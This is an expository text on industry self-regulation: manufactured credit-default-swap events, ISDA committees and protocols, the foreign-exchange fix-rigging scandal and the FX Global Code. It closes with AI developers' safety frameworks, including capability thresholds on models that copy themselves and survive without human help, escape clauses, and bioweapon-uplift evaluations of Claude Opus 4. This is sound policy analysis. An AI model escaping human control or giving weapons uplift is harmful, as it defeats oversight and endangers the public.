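In some of the market's worst disputes, an investor with a large position in swaps paid a company to default, or to avoid defaulting, so that the contract's plain words would give the investor the result it wanted, even without a biased committee.

In 2013, GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, held swaps that would pay out if Codere, a struggling Spanish gambling company, defaulted. GSO offered Codere a loan on condition that it paid the interest on a bond late. Codere paid late and got the loan. The committee ruled, as the contract's wording required, that this was a failure to pay, so GSO collected on its swaps.

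Hovnanian, an American housebuilder, agreed to a bolder version in late 2017. GSO, which had reportedly bought protection on about $330 million of Hovnanian's debt, offered the company cheap financing if it skipped an interest payment on bonds held by one of its own subsidiaries. The payment, due on 1 May 2018, was only about $1 million, and none of it was owed to outside investors. Hovnanian also issued new long-term bonds with a low interest rate, which would trade well below face value. Their low price would increase the payout at auction even though the company could pay its debts.

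Solus, a hedge fund that had sold protection, sued, but in January 2018 a federal judge refused to block the deal. In April the Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned that manufactured credit events might amount to market manipulation. At the end of May the parties settled, and Hovnanian paid the interest before its grace period ran out, so there was no credit event.

The scheme was a rational use of the contract for GSO. Most of the harm would have fallen on the sellers of protection and, if investors stopped trusting swaps to track real defaults, on the whole market. Other firms could have used the same tactic, so restraint by GSO alone would not have protected the market. This is the collective action problem again, and in this case a change in the contract's wording could reduce it.

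ISDA published an amendment in July 2019, three weeks after American and British regulators had jointly criticised such strategies. Under the amendment, a missed payment does not count as a credit event unless it results from or causes a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. A protocol applied the change to existing contracts in January 2020.

The amendment would probably have defeated the Hovnanian scheme, but it makes the committees' job harder. They can usually establish from the record whether a company missed a payment, while deciding whether it did so because its finances were worsening takes judgement, which a member's own position can influence more easily. The new wording also does not stop an investor who holds protection from pushing a weak company into a real default, because the company's finances do deteriorate in that case.

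### The committees give up some power

Meanwhile, the committees were shrinking. Members had to provide lawyers at short notice, and some feared lawsuits or investigations. In 2023 a committee ruled on whether the rescue of Credit Suisse had triggered swaps on the bank's debt. The 11 votes cast were a record low for a major case, according to IFR's *Credit Suisse saga exposes CDS market's creaking infrastructure*.

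Linklaters suggested adding up to three independent members to the committees, perhaps including a retired judge, and letting a simple majority refer hard questions to an independent panel. It did not suggest replacing the committees. After a consultation, ISDA (2024) reported broad support for many of the proposals, but objections to some from a significant minority. In IFR's *Lawyers welcome CDS panel proposals*, Julia Lu of the law firm Ashurst argued that the committees had worked well enough that drastic change was unnecessary.

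The first reform separated writing the committees' rules from applying them. In July 2025 all 11 voting members approved a new governance committee, according to a vote sheet published by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees. The governance committee can change the rules but, as ISDA (2025) explained in its proposal, cannot take part in rulings. In July 2026 it had 18 member firms: eight banks, five investment firms and five companies that provide clearing, data and similar services. The separation is only partial, because eight of the 18 firms were also voting members of the committees they were overseeing.

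The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (March 2026) would have the committees publish the main reasons for their rulings. They would leave out dissenting views unless the voting members agreed unanimously to include them. Leaving out dissents protects members from accusations of self-interest, but it hides the arguments an outsider would need to judge a close case.

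No independent member had joined by the annual appointments of April 2026. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers and three investment firms as voters for the Americas and Europe. A ruling needs nine of the 11 votes, so any three voters can block one. Simon Firth, who led the Linklaters review, said that regulators would really like "a completely independent DC", according to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025). Paul Allan, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, replied that retired English judges are difficult and expensive to find. The cost seems small relative to a market of about $9 trillion, even though that figure is notional.

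### A protocol that investors resisted

ISDA's members had spent decades securing the right to end their contracts as soon as a trading partner failed. After 2008, regulators wanted to limit that right when the partner was a very large bank, because a rush of cancellations would leave the authorities no time to transfer the bank's business to a sound owner. American and European laws allowed the authorities to delay cancellations for a short time, which is called a stay, but a court in another country might not respect it. A contract could also let a firm cancel its trades with a healthy subsidiary because the parent had failed.

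ISDA's 2014 Resolution Stay Protocol dealt with both problems by having firms accept the delay, usually of no more than two days, in the contract itself. Eighteen of the largest dealing banks signed that November, under pressure from regulators. In August the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which handles failed American banks, had criticised 11 large banks' plans for their own failure and told them to change these contracts. The banks also benefited, because each bank's signature made the others easier to wind down.

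Asset managers refused to follow. They argued that they could not voluntarily give up rights that protected their clients' money. They also had little to gain commercially, because an investment fund does not need its own resolution plan. Suppose that 100 funds each lose 1 by giving up the right to leave immediately, and that each gains 3 from a calmer market if all of them do so. If each fund's signature contributes equally to that calm, a fund that signs loses 1 and gains only 0.03 from its own decision, so it does better to keep its right and hope that the others give up theirs.

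Regulators had to change that calculation. Britain introduced rules in 2015, and the next year ISDA offered a version of its protocol that let investors accept the stays country by country, as local rules required. The Federal Reserve adopted its rule in September 2017, and the other American banking regulators soon followed. ISDA published a protocol for the American rules in July 2018, and the requirements took effect in stages between January 2019 and January 2020.

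The American rules applied to the largest banks, not directly to asset managers. But a client that wanted to keep trading with those banks had to accept the stay, either by signing the protocol or by amending its contracts separately. Since all the big banks faced the same requirement, none could attract clients by offering contracts without the stay. The New York Fed had used the same approach in 2005, when it made all the large dealers act together to enforce the rule on transfers.

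### A protocol that almost everyone wanted

Firms adopted the LIBOR protocol much faster. In January 2020 ISDA (2020) announced that it would provide replacement rates, known as fallbacks, for old contracts as well as new ones. Many old swaps required someone to ask major banks for quotes if LIBOR was unavailable. That might have worked for a day, but not once LIBOR had ended permanently, because banks had no obligation to keep answering.

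The new terms replaced LIBOR with an overnight rate, compounded over the interest period, plus a fixed margin. The margin was the median gap between the two rates over five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR it came to 0.26161 percentage points, so if SOFR, the dollar overnight rate, compounded to 4.00%, the contract would pay 4.26161%. Some firms would do slightly better under this formula than under another, at their trading partners' expense, but both sides avoided the much larger risk of holding a contract with no usable interest rate.

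The protocol opened on 23 October 2020, after the US Department of Justice said it did not intend to challenge it under antitrust law. By 25 January 2021, when the new terms took effect, more than 12,000 entities had signed. This figure is not directly comparable with the 18 banks of 2014, because an asset manager can sign separately for each of its funds. But investors who had refused to accept the stay until rules required it signed the LIBOR protocol in large numbers within three months.

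Regulators pressed for both protocols, so official encouragement alone cannot explain the difference. In 2014 an investor that refused to sign kept a valuable right, and the public bore most of the risk. In 2020 a firm that refused was left with a defective contract, because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had said it would not make banks support LIBOR after 2021. The Bank of England and the FCA had also told British banks and insurers to prepare. Because regulators had made the old terms unworkable, firms had reason to sign without a rule requiring it.

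A protocol applied only to the firms that chose to sign it and the kinds of contract it covered. In March 2022 Congress passed a law supplying a replacement rate for American contracts that still lacked a workable one.

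## Currency-trading codes before and after the rigging scandal, 2008 to 2026

ISDA's protocols change the terms of contracts, which courts can enforce. The codes for currency dealers mostly set standards of good conduct, such as keeping clients' orders secret, and left each bank to police its own traders. Traders at several of the world's largest banks ignored them for years. After regulators fined the banks in 2014, central banks and dealers wrote a fuller code, the FX (foreign exchange) Global Code. By June 2026 a public index listed 1,549 commitments to it, though each firm still decides what it must do to comply.

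### The codes that traders already had

In April 2013 the currency market turned over more than $5 trillion a day. The scandal concerned the spot market, where two parties exchange currencies at an agreed rate, usually within two business days. The British regulator had no detailed rules for spot trading, but industry bodies had published codes for currency dealers since 1975, as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) noted in its 2014 penalty notice against Citibank.

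Two of these codes applied in London at the time of the misconduct: the Non-Investment Products Code and the Model Code of ACI, an international association of financial-market professionals. In New York, the Foreign Exchange Committee, an industry group sponsored by the New York Fed, had its own guidelines.

The London codes already covered the main abuses. They described manipulation as "unacceptable trading behaviour" and required managers to stop staff from using electronic dealing systems to create artificial prices. Firms also had to manage the conflict between handling clients' orders and trading for themselves. The codes described keeping client information confidential as "essential for the preservation of a reputable and efficient market place".

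In *Black and white conduct in a world with fifty shades of grey*, an article for the FCA, Measor (2017) concedes that the British code was imperfect but says the market did not follow it anyway. The Fair and Effective Markets Review, an official British inquiry, examined why such codes had failed. According to the FCA (2018), it found that they gave traders little guidance, were rarely updated and had no "teeth".

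### Buying €542 million before a quarter past one

Investors often ask a bank to exchange currency at "the fix", a benchmark rate based on trading at a set time of day. The two most widely used fixes were the WM/Reuters fix at 4pm and the European Central Bank (ECB) fix at 1:15pm, both London time. Pension funds and asset managers also used these rates to value their portfolios.

A bank that accepts such an order agrees to the trade before anyone knows the rate. If the client wants to buy euros, the bank buys them in the market around the time of the fix and sells them to the client at the fix. It profits if the fix is higher than the average price it paid, and loses money if the fix is lower. Buying in advance is a legitimate way to manage this risk, but heavy buying just before the fix can push the rate up, which helps the bank and costs the client money.

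Traders at rival banks used private chat rooms to tell each other about their clients' orders, which improved their chances of rigging exchange rates. Their groups had names such as "the 3 musketeers" and "the A-team", according to the FCA.

The FCA's notice against Citibank describes one of these trades. Citi's clients had placed net orders to buy €83 million at the ECB fix, so Citi would gain if the rate rose. Between 12:51 and 1:10pm, traders at Citi and four other firms compared their orders. Two of the firms had euros to sell, which could have pushed the rate down. Those two sold their euros to outsiders before the fix, and one told Citi it should now be "nice and clear to mangle". The other two had euros to buy and passed Citi orders for €26 million and €49 million. After more trades of this kind, Citi had €542 million to buy, about six and a half times what its clients had ordered.

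Citi's traders believed the ECB took its rate from the first trade after 1:15:00 on the electronic platform EBS. In the 15 seconds before that time, they placed four orders, each larger than the last and above the best price on offer.

| Time | Euros Citi offered to buy | Citi's price in dollars | Best price on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:14:45 | 25 million | 1.3216 | 1.32159 |
| 1:14:49 | 50 million | 1.3218 | 1.32176 |
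| 1:14:54 | 100 million | 1.3220 | 1.32190 |
| 1:14:57 | 400 million | 1.3222 | 1.32205 |

Over about half a minute, Citi made 73% of purchases on the platform. The first trade at 1:15 was at 1.3222, and the ECB published that figure as the fix. Citi made $99,000. Traders in the chat rooms called its performance "impressive" and "lovely".

The profit on the €542 million was less than two hundredths of a cent per euro. At that margin, Citi would have earned about $15,000 on its own clients' €83 million, so most of the gain came from the extra euros it had agreed to buy. As with LIBOR, a client who paid slightly too much had no practical way to notice.

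Traders also tried to trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which tell a bank to trade if the price reaches a certain level. A trader who knew that level could push the price to it and profit from the trade that followed.

Citi had some warning in August 2011, when a client complained that a Citi trader outside London had shared the client's confidential information with another bank in a chat room. Citi dismissed the trader and reminded staff of their duties. It had introduced automatic monitoring of its London chat rooms a month earlier, but the software missed the messages that the FCA later found. Citi also offered compliance training on currency trading, but it was optional and few staff attended.

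Officials had also heard about part of the practice. The Bank of England ran a group of chief currency dealers, where it learned that banks were discussing their orders in chat rooms before the fix and offsetting them against each other. The FCA accepted that offsetting orders could be legitimate, but held each bank responsible for controlling the risks.

### The fines

In November 2014, British, American and Swiss regulators fined five banks a total of $3.38 billion. Alliance News' *RBS, HSBC among five banks fined over foreign exchange rigging* gives the British and American fines for each bank.

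| Bank | FCA (UK) | CFTC (US) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank | $358 million | $310 million | $668 million |
| JPMorgan Chase | $352 million | $310 million | $662 million |
| UBS | $371 million | $290 million | $661 million |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | $344 million | $290 million | $634 million |
| HSBC | $343 million | $275 million | $618 million |

Barclays settled with the FCA later and paid £284 million, the largest fine that the FCA or its predecessor had ever imposed.

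Because the FCA had no detailed rules for spot trading, it fined Citi for breaching a general duty to organise and control its business with reasonable care. It cited the voluntary codes as evidence that the market had long understood the risks. So the old codes had some legal use after the misconduct was discovered, even though they had not prevented it.

These penalties were large enough to deter traders and their managers if they had expected them. If Citi had made $99,000 on every working day of the period in the FCA's notice, from January 2008 to October 2013, it would have earned about $150 million. Its fines from the two regulators were more than four times that. The weak point in the compliance condition was the chance of detection. The notice covers more than a year after Barclays' first LIBOR fine in June 2012, which suggests that a large penalty for rigging one benchmark did not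 quickly stop the rigging of another.

### Fifty-five principles

The Fair and Effective Markets Review recommended a new code for the global currency market. Central banks and market participants from 20 jurisdictions wrote it together, according to the *FX Global Code* web page of the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), which was formed in May 2017 to maintain the Code. The committee includes both central banks and private firms, so dealers do not have the sole control over the rules that the banks' trade association had over LIBOR's.

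The Code has 55 principles under six headings: ethics, governance, execution of trades, information sharing, risk management and compliance, and confirmation and settlement. Some are very general, such as the first, that firms should strive for the highest ethical standards. Others deal with specific practices, and an annex gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. The Code covers banks, central banks, investment funds, companies' treasury departments, brokers and trading platforms, but not the general public.

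The GFXC's *FX Global Code* states in its foreword that it imposes no legal obligations. A firm that breaks the law cannot use the code as a defence.

The committee reviews the Code about every three years. The GFXC's *Outcomes of the 3-year Review of the FX Global Code* (2021) describes disclosure cover sheets, new standard forms on which dealers can explain how they handle orders. The December 2024 revision changed five of the 55 principles, mainly to reduce the risk that one side of a trade pays and the other does not, and to make firms more open about how they use clients' data (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The next review is due in 2027, and a survey to decide its scope was planned for August 2026 (Lambert, *GFXC Updates on Adherence, Settlement and Lines Up Next Review*, 2026).

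Regular revision addresses one criticism of the earlier codes, that they soon went out of date. It also gives dealers and their clients a chance to argue over the rules each time.

### The fight over last look

The most disputed practice was last look, a dealer's right to reject a trade after seeing the client's order. Most electronic currency trading takes place outside central exchanges, with each dealer sending prices to many clients at once. Several clients may try to trade on the same price, or a request may arrive after the market has moved. Last look gives the dealer a moment to check the client's credit and the current price before accepting the trade.

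Suppose a client asks to buy €10 million at a quoted price of $1.1000 per euro. While the dealer checks the price, the market moves by $0.0003 per euro, worth $3,000 on this trade. Dealers design this check in one of two ways.

| Market price during the check | Symmetric check | Asymmetric check |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1.1003, so the dealer would lose $3,000 | Dealer rejects | Dealer rejects |
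| Falls to 1.0997, so the dealer would gain $3,000 | Dealer rejects | Dealer accepts at 1.1000 |

Under the asymmetric check, the dealer accepts the trade only when the price has moved in its favour or has hardly moved. Some dealers instead accept the trade and give the client the better price. The Code allows both kinds of check if the dealer explains how price changes affect its decision.

A harder question was whether the dealer could trade for itself on the client's order during the check. In the example, the dealer could buy €10 million at 1.1000 as soon as the request arrived. If the price rose to 1.1003, it could reject the request and sell the euros for a profit of $3,000. If the price fell, it could accept the request, sell the client the euros at 1.1000 and break even. A rejected client would have to pay the higher price, which the dealer's own purchase might have helped cause.

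The first version of the Code called such trading "likely inconsistent with good market practice". The committee asked for comments on the day it published the Code and received 33 responses, about half of them from banks (GFXC 2017). About a third of respondents thought that such trading could sometimes help clients. For example, a small bank might have to buy the currency from a larger bank before it could serve a customer. A dealer that could protect itself during the check might also offer better prices and reject fewer trades. On this view, clients could decide for themselves whether to accept the practice, as long as dealers disclosed it.

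About two thirds of respondents, including banks, asset managers and trading platforms, opposed the practice. They argued that it gave the dealer an unfair advantage and could leak the client's plans to the market. Disclosure would not solve the problem, because clients on anonymous platforms don't know which dealer they are trading with. Most respondents wanted stricter wording. ACI asked the committee to drop the word "likely", according to FX Markets' *ACI joins voices calling for changes to Principle 17*.

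Most of the respondents who favoured stricter wording were banks, and they had commercial as well as ethical reasons to support a restriction. Some firms use last look to reject their clients' requests but also have their own requests rejected by other dealers. A common rule also makes a dealer that gives up the practice less likely to lose out to rivals that keep it.

In December 2017 the committee deleted "likely" and wrote that dealers "should not" trade on the client's information during the check. It made an exception for the small banks' arrangement. To qualify, the dealer must have an explicit understanding with the client that it will cover the trade first and take no market risk, and it must pass on everything it buys. Some respondents had asked for an end to last look, but the committee treated that as outside the consultation's scope.

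Last look remained contentious under this rule. It drew more comments than any other subject in a 2019 survey, and firms complained that dealers' explanations varied widely in quality. The GFXC (2021) left the principle unchanged but issued separate guidance. Under this guidance, dealers should add no delay beyond the time needed for the checks, disclose the shortest and longest time a check can take, and explain a rejected trade to any client who asks. The guidance is not part of the Code, so firms that sign up to the Code do not commit to following it.

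Enforcement depends largely on clients. The guidance lists warning signs they can check for in their own records, such as a high rejection rate, rejections that take longer than acceptances, or prices that regularly move against them after they trade with a particular firm. It gives no figures for how often dealers reject trades, so it does not show whether the 2017 rule changed their behaviour.

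Progress on disclosure has also been slow. The GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2026) record that few dealers and platforms used the disclosure cover sheets. The committee's working group said this was because awareness was low and the sheets are voluntary and separate from the Code.

### What a signature promises

A firm signs up to the Code by adopting a short Statement of Commitment. In it, the firm confirms that it has reviewed the Code, is committed to acting consistently with it, and has taken "appropriate steps" to bring its business into line. The GFXC says the Statement gives clients and trading partners "a positive signal".

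Each firm decides which steps are appropriate for the size and complexity of its currency business. The committee expected most firms to need six to twelve months to prepare. A large bank might have to write new policies and train hundreds of traders, while a company that buys currency a few times a month could do much less. The New York Fed's *FX Global Code* page links to an online questionnaire that shows firms which principles apply to them.

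This flexibility lets very different firms use the Code, but it makes a signed Statement a weaker signal of good conduct. The Statement requires no outside audit and sets no penalty for a firm that signs it and changes nothing. The committee suggests that firms consider renewing their Statements after each revision, but does not require it. A careless bank can therefore sign almost as easily as a careful one, and may have more reason to. The same kind of adverse selection weakened Responsible Care.

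The Statement is still of some use to clients because it gives them a common standard to ask about, and a firm that has publicly accepted the Code cannot easily claim that it didn't know the rules. A bank's compliance department can also use the Statement to insist on changes that traders would otherwise resist. But these benefits depend on someone at the bank or among its clients following up on the promise.

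### Who has signed

More than 100 firms had signed by April 2018, according to the GFXC's *Press Releases* page, and the following month the committee created a global index of the public registers that list them. The GFXC (2025) reported that the index contained 1,388 Statements by December 2025, but only 44 were new that year. The total reached 1,549 in June 2026, but 120 of the 161 additions since December came from including Indonesia's existing register. The GFXC's chairman acknowledged that growth had slowed.

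The total is a poor measure of how much of the market has signed. A banking group can make one Statement for the whole group or a separate one for each subsidiary, and the index does not weight entries by how much currency each signatory trades. The signatories include central banks as well as dealers, investors and ordinary companies.

Many large investors have not signed. In June 2026 a working group was drafting a letter to them, and it had already written to companies in some countries. Its webinars for investment professionals had drawn more than 4,500 registrations.

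Part of the difficulty is the work it takes to find out what the Code requires. At the same meeting, the Australian investor QIC said it had set up a group from its legal, risk, trading and human-resources teams, and that it repeats the full assessment every three years. CIBC Asset Management in Canada had found it hard to check whether it complied with some of the principles on executing trades, although the online questionnaire helped.

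Some also fear that the commitment will grow. ACI supports the Code and encourages investors to sign it, but objected, in a response published by the GFXC, that proposed changes would turn general principles into specific requirements. It listed this as a possible obstacle to adoption.

Investors also gain less from signing than dealers do. A dealer needs clients to trust it with their orders, and after 2014 dealers had reputations to repair. A pension fund is usually the client in a currency trade, so it has fewer people to reassure. It benefits when dealers behave better whether or not it signs, and it can ask its dealers about their Statements without making one itself.

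### Central banks as customers

Central banks can make signing more valuable because dealers want their business. Measor mentioned a proposal for central banks to refuse to deal with firms that did not follow the relevant codes, and called it "a real threat". A dealer they refused would lose a prestigious client, and its other customers might wonder what was wrong.

The public statements have been milder. When the Bank of England renewed its commitment to the 2021 version, it said it "strongly encourages" its regular trading partners to adhere, according to FF News' *Bank of England renews its commitment*. The European Union's central banks all renewed their commitments in October 2025 and urged other firms to do the same, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European System of Central Banks renews Statements of Commitment* (2025). The banks did not say in either statement that they would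 stop dealing with firms that refuse.

Committee membership is another incentive to sign. The GFXC notes that firms may use the Statement in connection with membership of some regional currency committees. A seat gives a dealer access to central bankers and a say in future rules, so a requirement to sign would matter to the largest firms, but it would have little effect on the thousands of investors and companies with no prospect of one.

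Even a strict condition of this kind would enforce signing the code rather than following it. A central bank can easily check a public register to see whether a dealer has signed, but it would need the dealer's records to learn whether the dealer misuses other clients' orders. The chemical distributors' association described earlier went further by removing members that refused an outside check.

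### A voluntary code with a regulator behind it

Britain also puts pressure on individual traders and managers through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Most bank staff must follow the regime's conduct rules, and the FCA can take action against them personally. Rule 5 requires them to "observe proper standards of market conduct". For bank staff, this rule also covers activities that the FCA does not otherwise regulate, including spot currency trading.

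Rule 5 does not define proper standards for each market, so the FCA proposed in 2017 to recognise certain industry codes as descriptions of them. Following a recognised code will "tend to indicate" that an employee has complied with the rule. Recognition lasts three years, to encourage code writers to keep their codes up to date. The FCA's *Recognised industry codes* page lists the FX Global Code's current recognition as running from November 2025 to November 2028.

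Suppose a trader in London tells a friend at another bank about a client's large order. In deciding whether the trader had broken Rule 5, the FCA could use the Code's principles on confidential information as evidence of what a competent trader should have known. It would not need to show that the trader's employer had signed the Code. It could also ask whether the responsible manager had taken reasonable steps to train and monitor staff.

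ISDA (2018) objected that recognition could give voluntary codes "quasi-regulatory status". Firms might then stop submitting codes for recognition, or write them defensively, which would make them less useful to traders. ISDA pointed to passages in the FCA's proposal, including a statement that the policy would enhance the regulator's ability to act against misconduct. It asked the FCA to confirm that compliance would remain "truly voluntary in practice". In their *Consultation response CP17/37* (2018), AFME and UK Finance shared many of the concerns that ISDA and other trade bodies had raised.

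The FCA made several concessions in July 2018. It said it would not supervise firms directly against market codes or take action based solely on a breach of one. Recognising a code would not give it a new basis for enforcement, and staff could meet proper standards in ways other than following the code. Before acting, it would consider whether misconduct was deliberate or conduct fell below what one could reasonably expect, and whether it had harmed consumers or distorted the market. The FCA also shelved a proposal to apply a similar duty to firms' wholly unregulated business, which some respondents had called regulation "by the backdoor".

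ISDA still had a point about what happens in practice. A manager who follows the Code can cite it if the regulator asks questions, while one who departs from it has to show that the alternative was just as good, so most compliance departments will prefer to follow it. But this pressure comes from Rule 5, which was already compulsory, and the FCA would consider relevant codes as evidence even without recognising them.

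The arrangement also keeps firms from escaping the rules by not signing, a common weakness of voluntary codes. The FCA said signatories were no more likely to be held accountable than anyone else, so a London bank gains no legal protection by refusing to sign. Firms outside the FCA's authority do not face the same pressure, and some respondents complained that this put authorised firms at a disadvantage. The FCA accepted that higher standards might cost more, but argued that they could also attract customers.

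### Has conduct improved?

Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Risk, Transparency in Focus for Global FX Code Review* (2024) reports that Gerardo García of the Bank of Mexico, who chaired the GFXC until June 2026, believed the Code had helped inhibit the kinds of manipulation seen in earlier scandals. This is plausible, but García offered it as a judgement rather than a measurement.

Several other changes would have discouraged the same conduct. The banks had paid billions of dollars in fines before the Code existed. Citi banned its currency business from using chat rooms shared with other banks in January 2013, more than four years before the Code came out. British managers had also become personally answerable for how they supervised their staff. Secret manipulation is also hard to count, so a fall in known cases could mean that traders are behaving better or that they are hiding manipulation better.

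### Does the other side pay?

The best figures concern settlement risk, the danger that a firm pays out one currency and never receives the other. On 26 June 1974, German authorities closed the bank Herstatt after it had received Deutsche marks from its trading partners but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in New York. Other banks then held back their own payments, and the international payment system froze.

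Firms have two main defences. The first is a payment-versus-payment system, in which each payment goes through only if the other does. The largest such system, CLS, opened in 2002 and now handles 18 currencies. The second is netting of routine payments, in which two banks that owe each other money on the same day pay only the difference. Under the Code, firms should use payment-versus-payment where they can and reduce their exposure in other ways where they can't.

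The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has used its three-yearly surveys of the currency market to try to measure the remaining risk. The results are hard to compare because the BIS has changed what it counts.

| Survey | What it counted | Share at risk | Amount at risk per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019, first estimate | Payments left after netting | 59% | $8.9 trillion |
| April 2019, later estimate | Trading that requires delivery of both currencies | 31% | $1.9 trillion |
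| April 2022 | Trading that requires delivery of both currencies | 31% | $2.2 trillion |
| April 2025 | Payments due before netting, including those within a banking group | 10% | $1.4 trillion |

The two figures for 2019 come from the same month's trading but differ because of the methods used. The higher one comes from *FX settlement risk remains significant* (2019), which also found that the share of payments with payment-versus-payment protection appeared to have fallen from 50% in 2013 to 40% in 2019, partly because trading had grown in currencies that CLS did not handle. *FX settlement risk* (2022) produced the lower figure and found no change in the share at risk between 2019 and 2022. The Code was almost five years old by the 2022 survey, but neither article provides evidence that settlement had become safer.

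The share of payments at risk fell from 31% to 10% after 2022, but *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026) says the 2025 results cannot be compared with those of the two earlier surveys. More than a third of the payments in the new total were between parts of the same banking group, where the risk is relatively low. Without them, the share at risk in 2025 was 15%.

A 2006 survey that used a similar method found 32% of payments at risk, so the share more than halved, to 15%, in 19 years. Most of the improvement came from netting, which rose from 12% of payments to 23%, while payment-versus-payment rose only from 54% to 56%.

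The Code deserves only limited credit for this improvement. It did not exist for the first 11 of those 19 years, and the figures do not show how much of the improvement came after 2017. Banks also had good reason to use netting without a code, because it saves them money by reducing the cash they need on hand, and automated services have made it easier. The 2024 revision strengthened the Code's advice on settlement, but the committee published it only three months before the April 2025 survey, too late to affect the results much.

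According to banks in the 2025 survey, about three quarters of the $1.4 trillion in unprotected payments could not have gone through a payment-versus-payment system, most often because the trading partner had no access to one. In other cases the system did not handle the currency or the type of trade. Central banks and system operators can remove these obstacles, but a bank cannot do so by promising to follow good practice.

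The remaining $347 billion a day was eligible for full protection but did not receive it. Trades between dealers made up $136 billion of this. Some banks had missed a deadline for submitting payments, and others found the payment schedules too tight or did not want the credit risk of paying through another bank. These payments come closest to measuring whether firms follow the Code's settlement advice when it is inconvenient. The GFXC now collects settlement figures for April and October each year using the BIS's method, so later results should show whether the amount is falling.

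## AI developers write their own safety frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Firms that sign the FX Global Code all accept the same text, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, each wrote their own safety framework. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies had adopted similar documents by early 2026.

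### The first three frameworks

Anthropic (2023) called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic took the idea of graded safety levels from biology laboratories and placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model.

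A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model can cross one between tests, so Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It also designed the tests to give a warning early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units, just before the warning point, would be tested again at 396, still well below 600.

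OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the new version no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk. According to OpenAI, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence on each model and tells the company's leadership whether it thinks the model is safe enough to release.

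Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had released the third version by September 2025. The company calls the framework's thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, is probably still in force in December 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August OpenAI was rewriting it because a new model, Astra, had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the threshold, and still linked to the April 2025 version.

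### A promise to pause, and a way out of it

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It expected the level 3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

The policy also contained an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its own commitment. The clause was narrow in the first version. In a separate note, Anthropic ruled out using the danger of other companies' models to justify a looser standard, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

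The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) widened the clause, according to Williams and Freund. The table compares the original wording with that of the 2025 version, the last before 2026.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
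| What Anthropic might do | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Lower its required safeguards |
| What it would do in return | Consult governments and, as far as possible, explain itself publicly | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |

In the later version, Anthropic reasoned that if another company's dangerous model already existed, its own would add little risk. This may be true of any one developer, but if two developers have such a clause and each believes the other is about to cross a threshold without safeguards, both can lower their own. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent to its own.

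In the 2025 version, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw or delete the model, though it expected to do so rarely.

People disagree about how firm Anthropic's promise to pause was. Williams and Freund report that many readers took it as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The two had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they note that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Others argue that the promise was stronger than Anthropic suggested when dropping it in February 2026.

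### One threshold, from test to release

Anthropic had to apply its threshold for weapons of mass destruction in May 2025, before it released its model Claude Opus 4. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic compares what these people could do with the model to what they could have done with the online resources of 2023.

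Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests with outside firms, including Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, according to the company's *System Card* (2025). In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude scored 63%.

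| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules out the threshold; over 80% counts as reaching it | 83% and 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Concern if the model matches experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
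| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | A workable design that also evades screening | No design did both |

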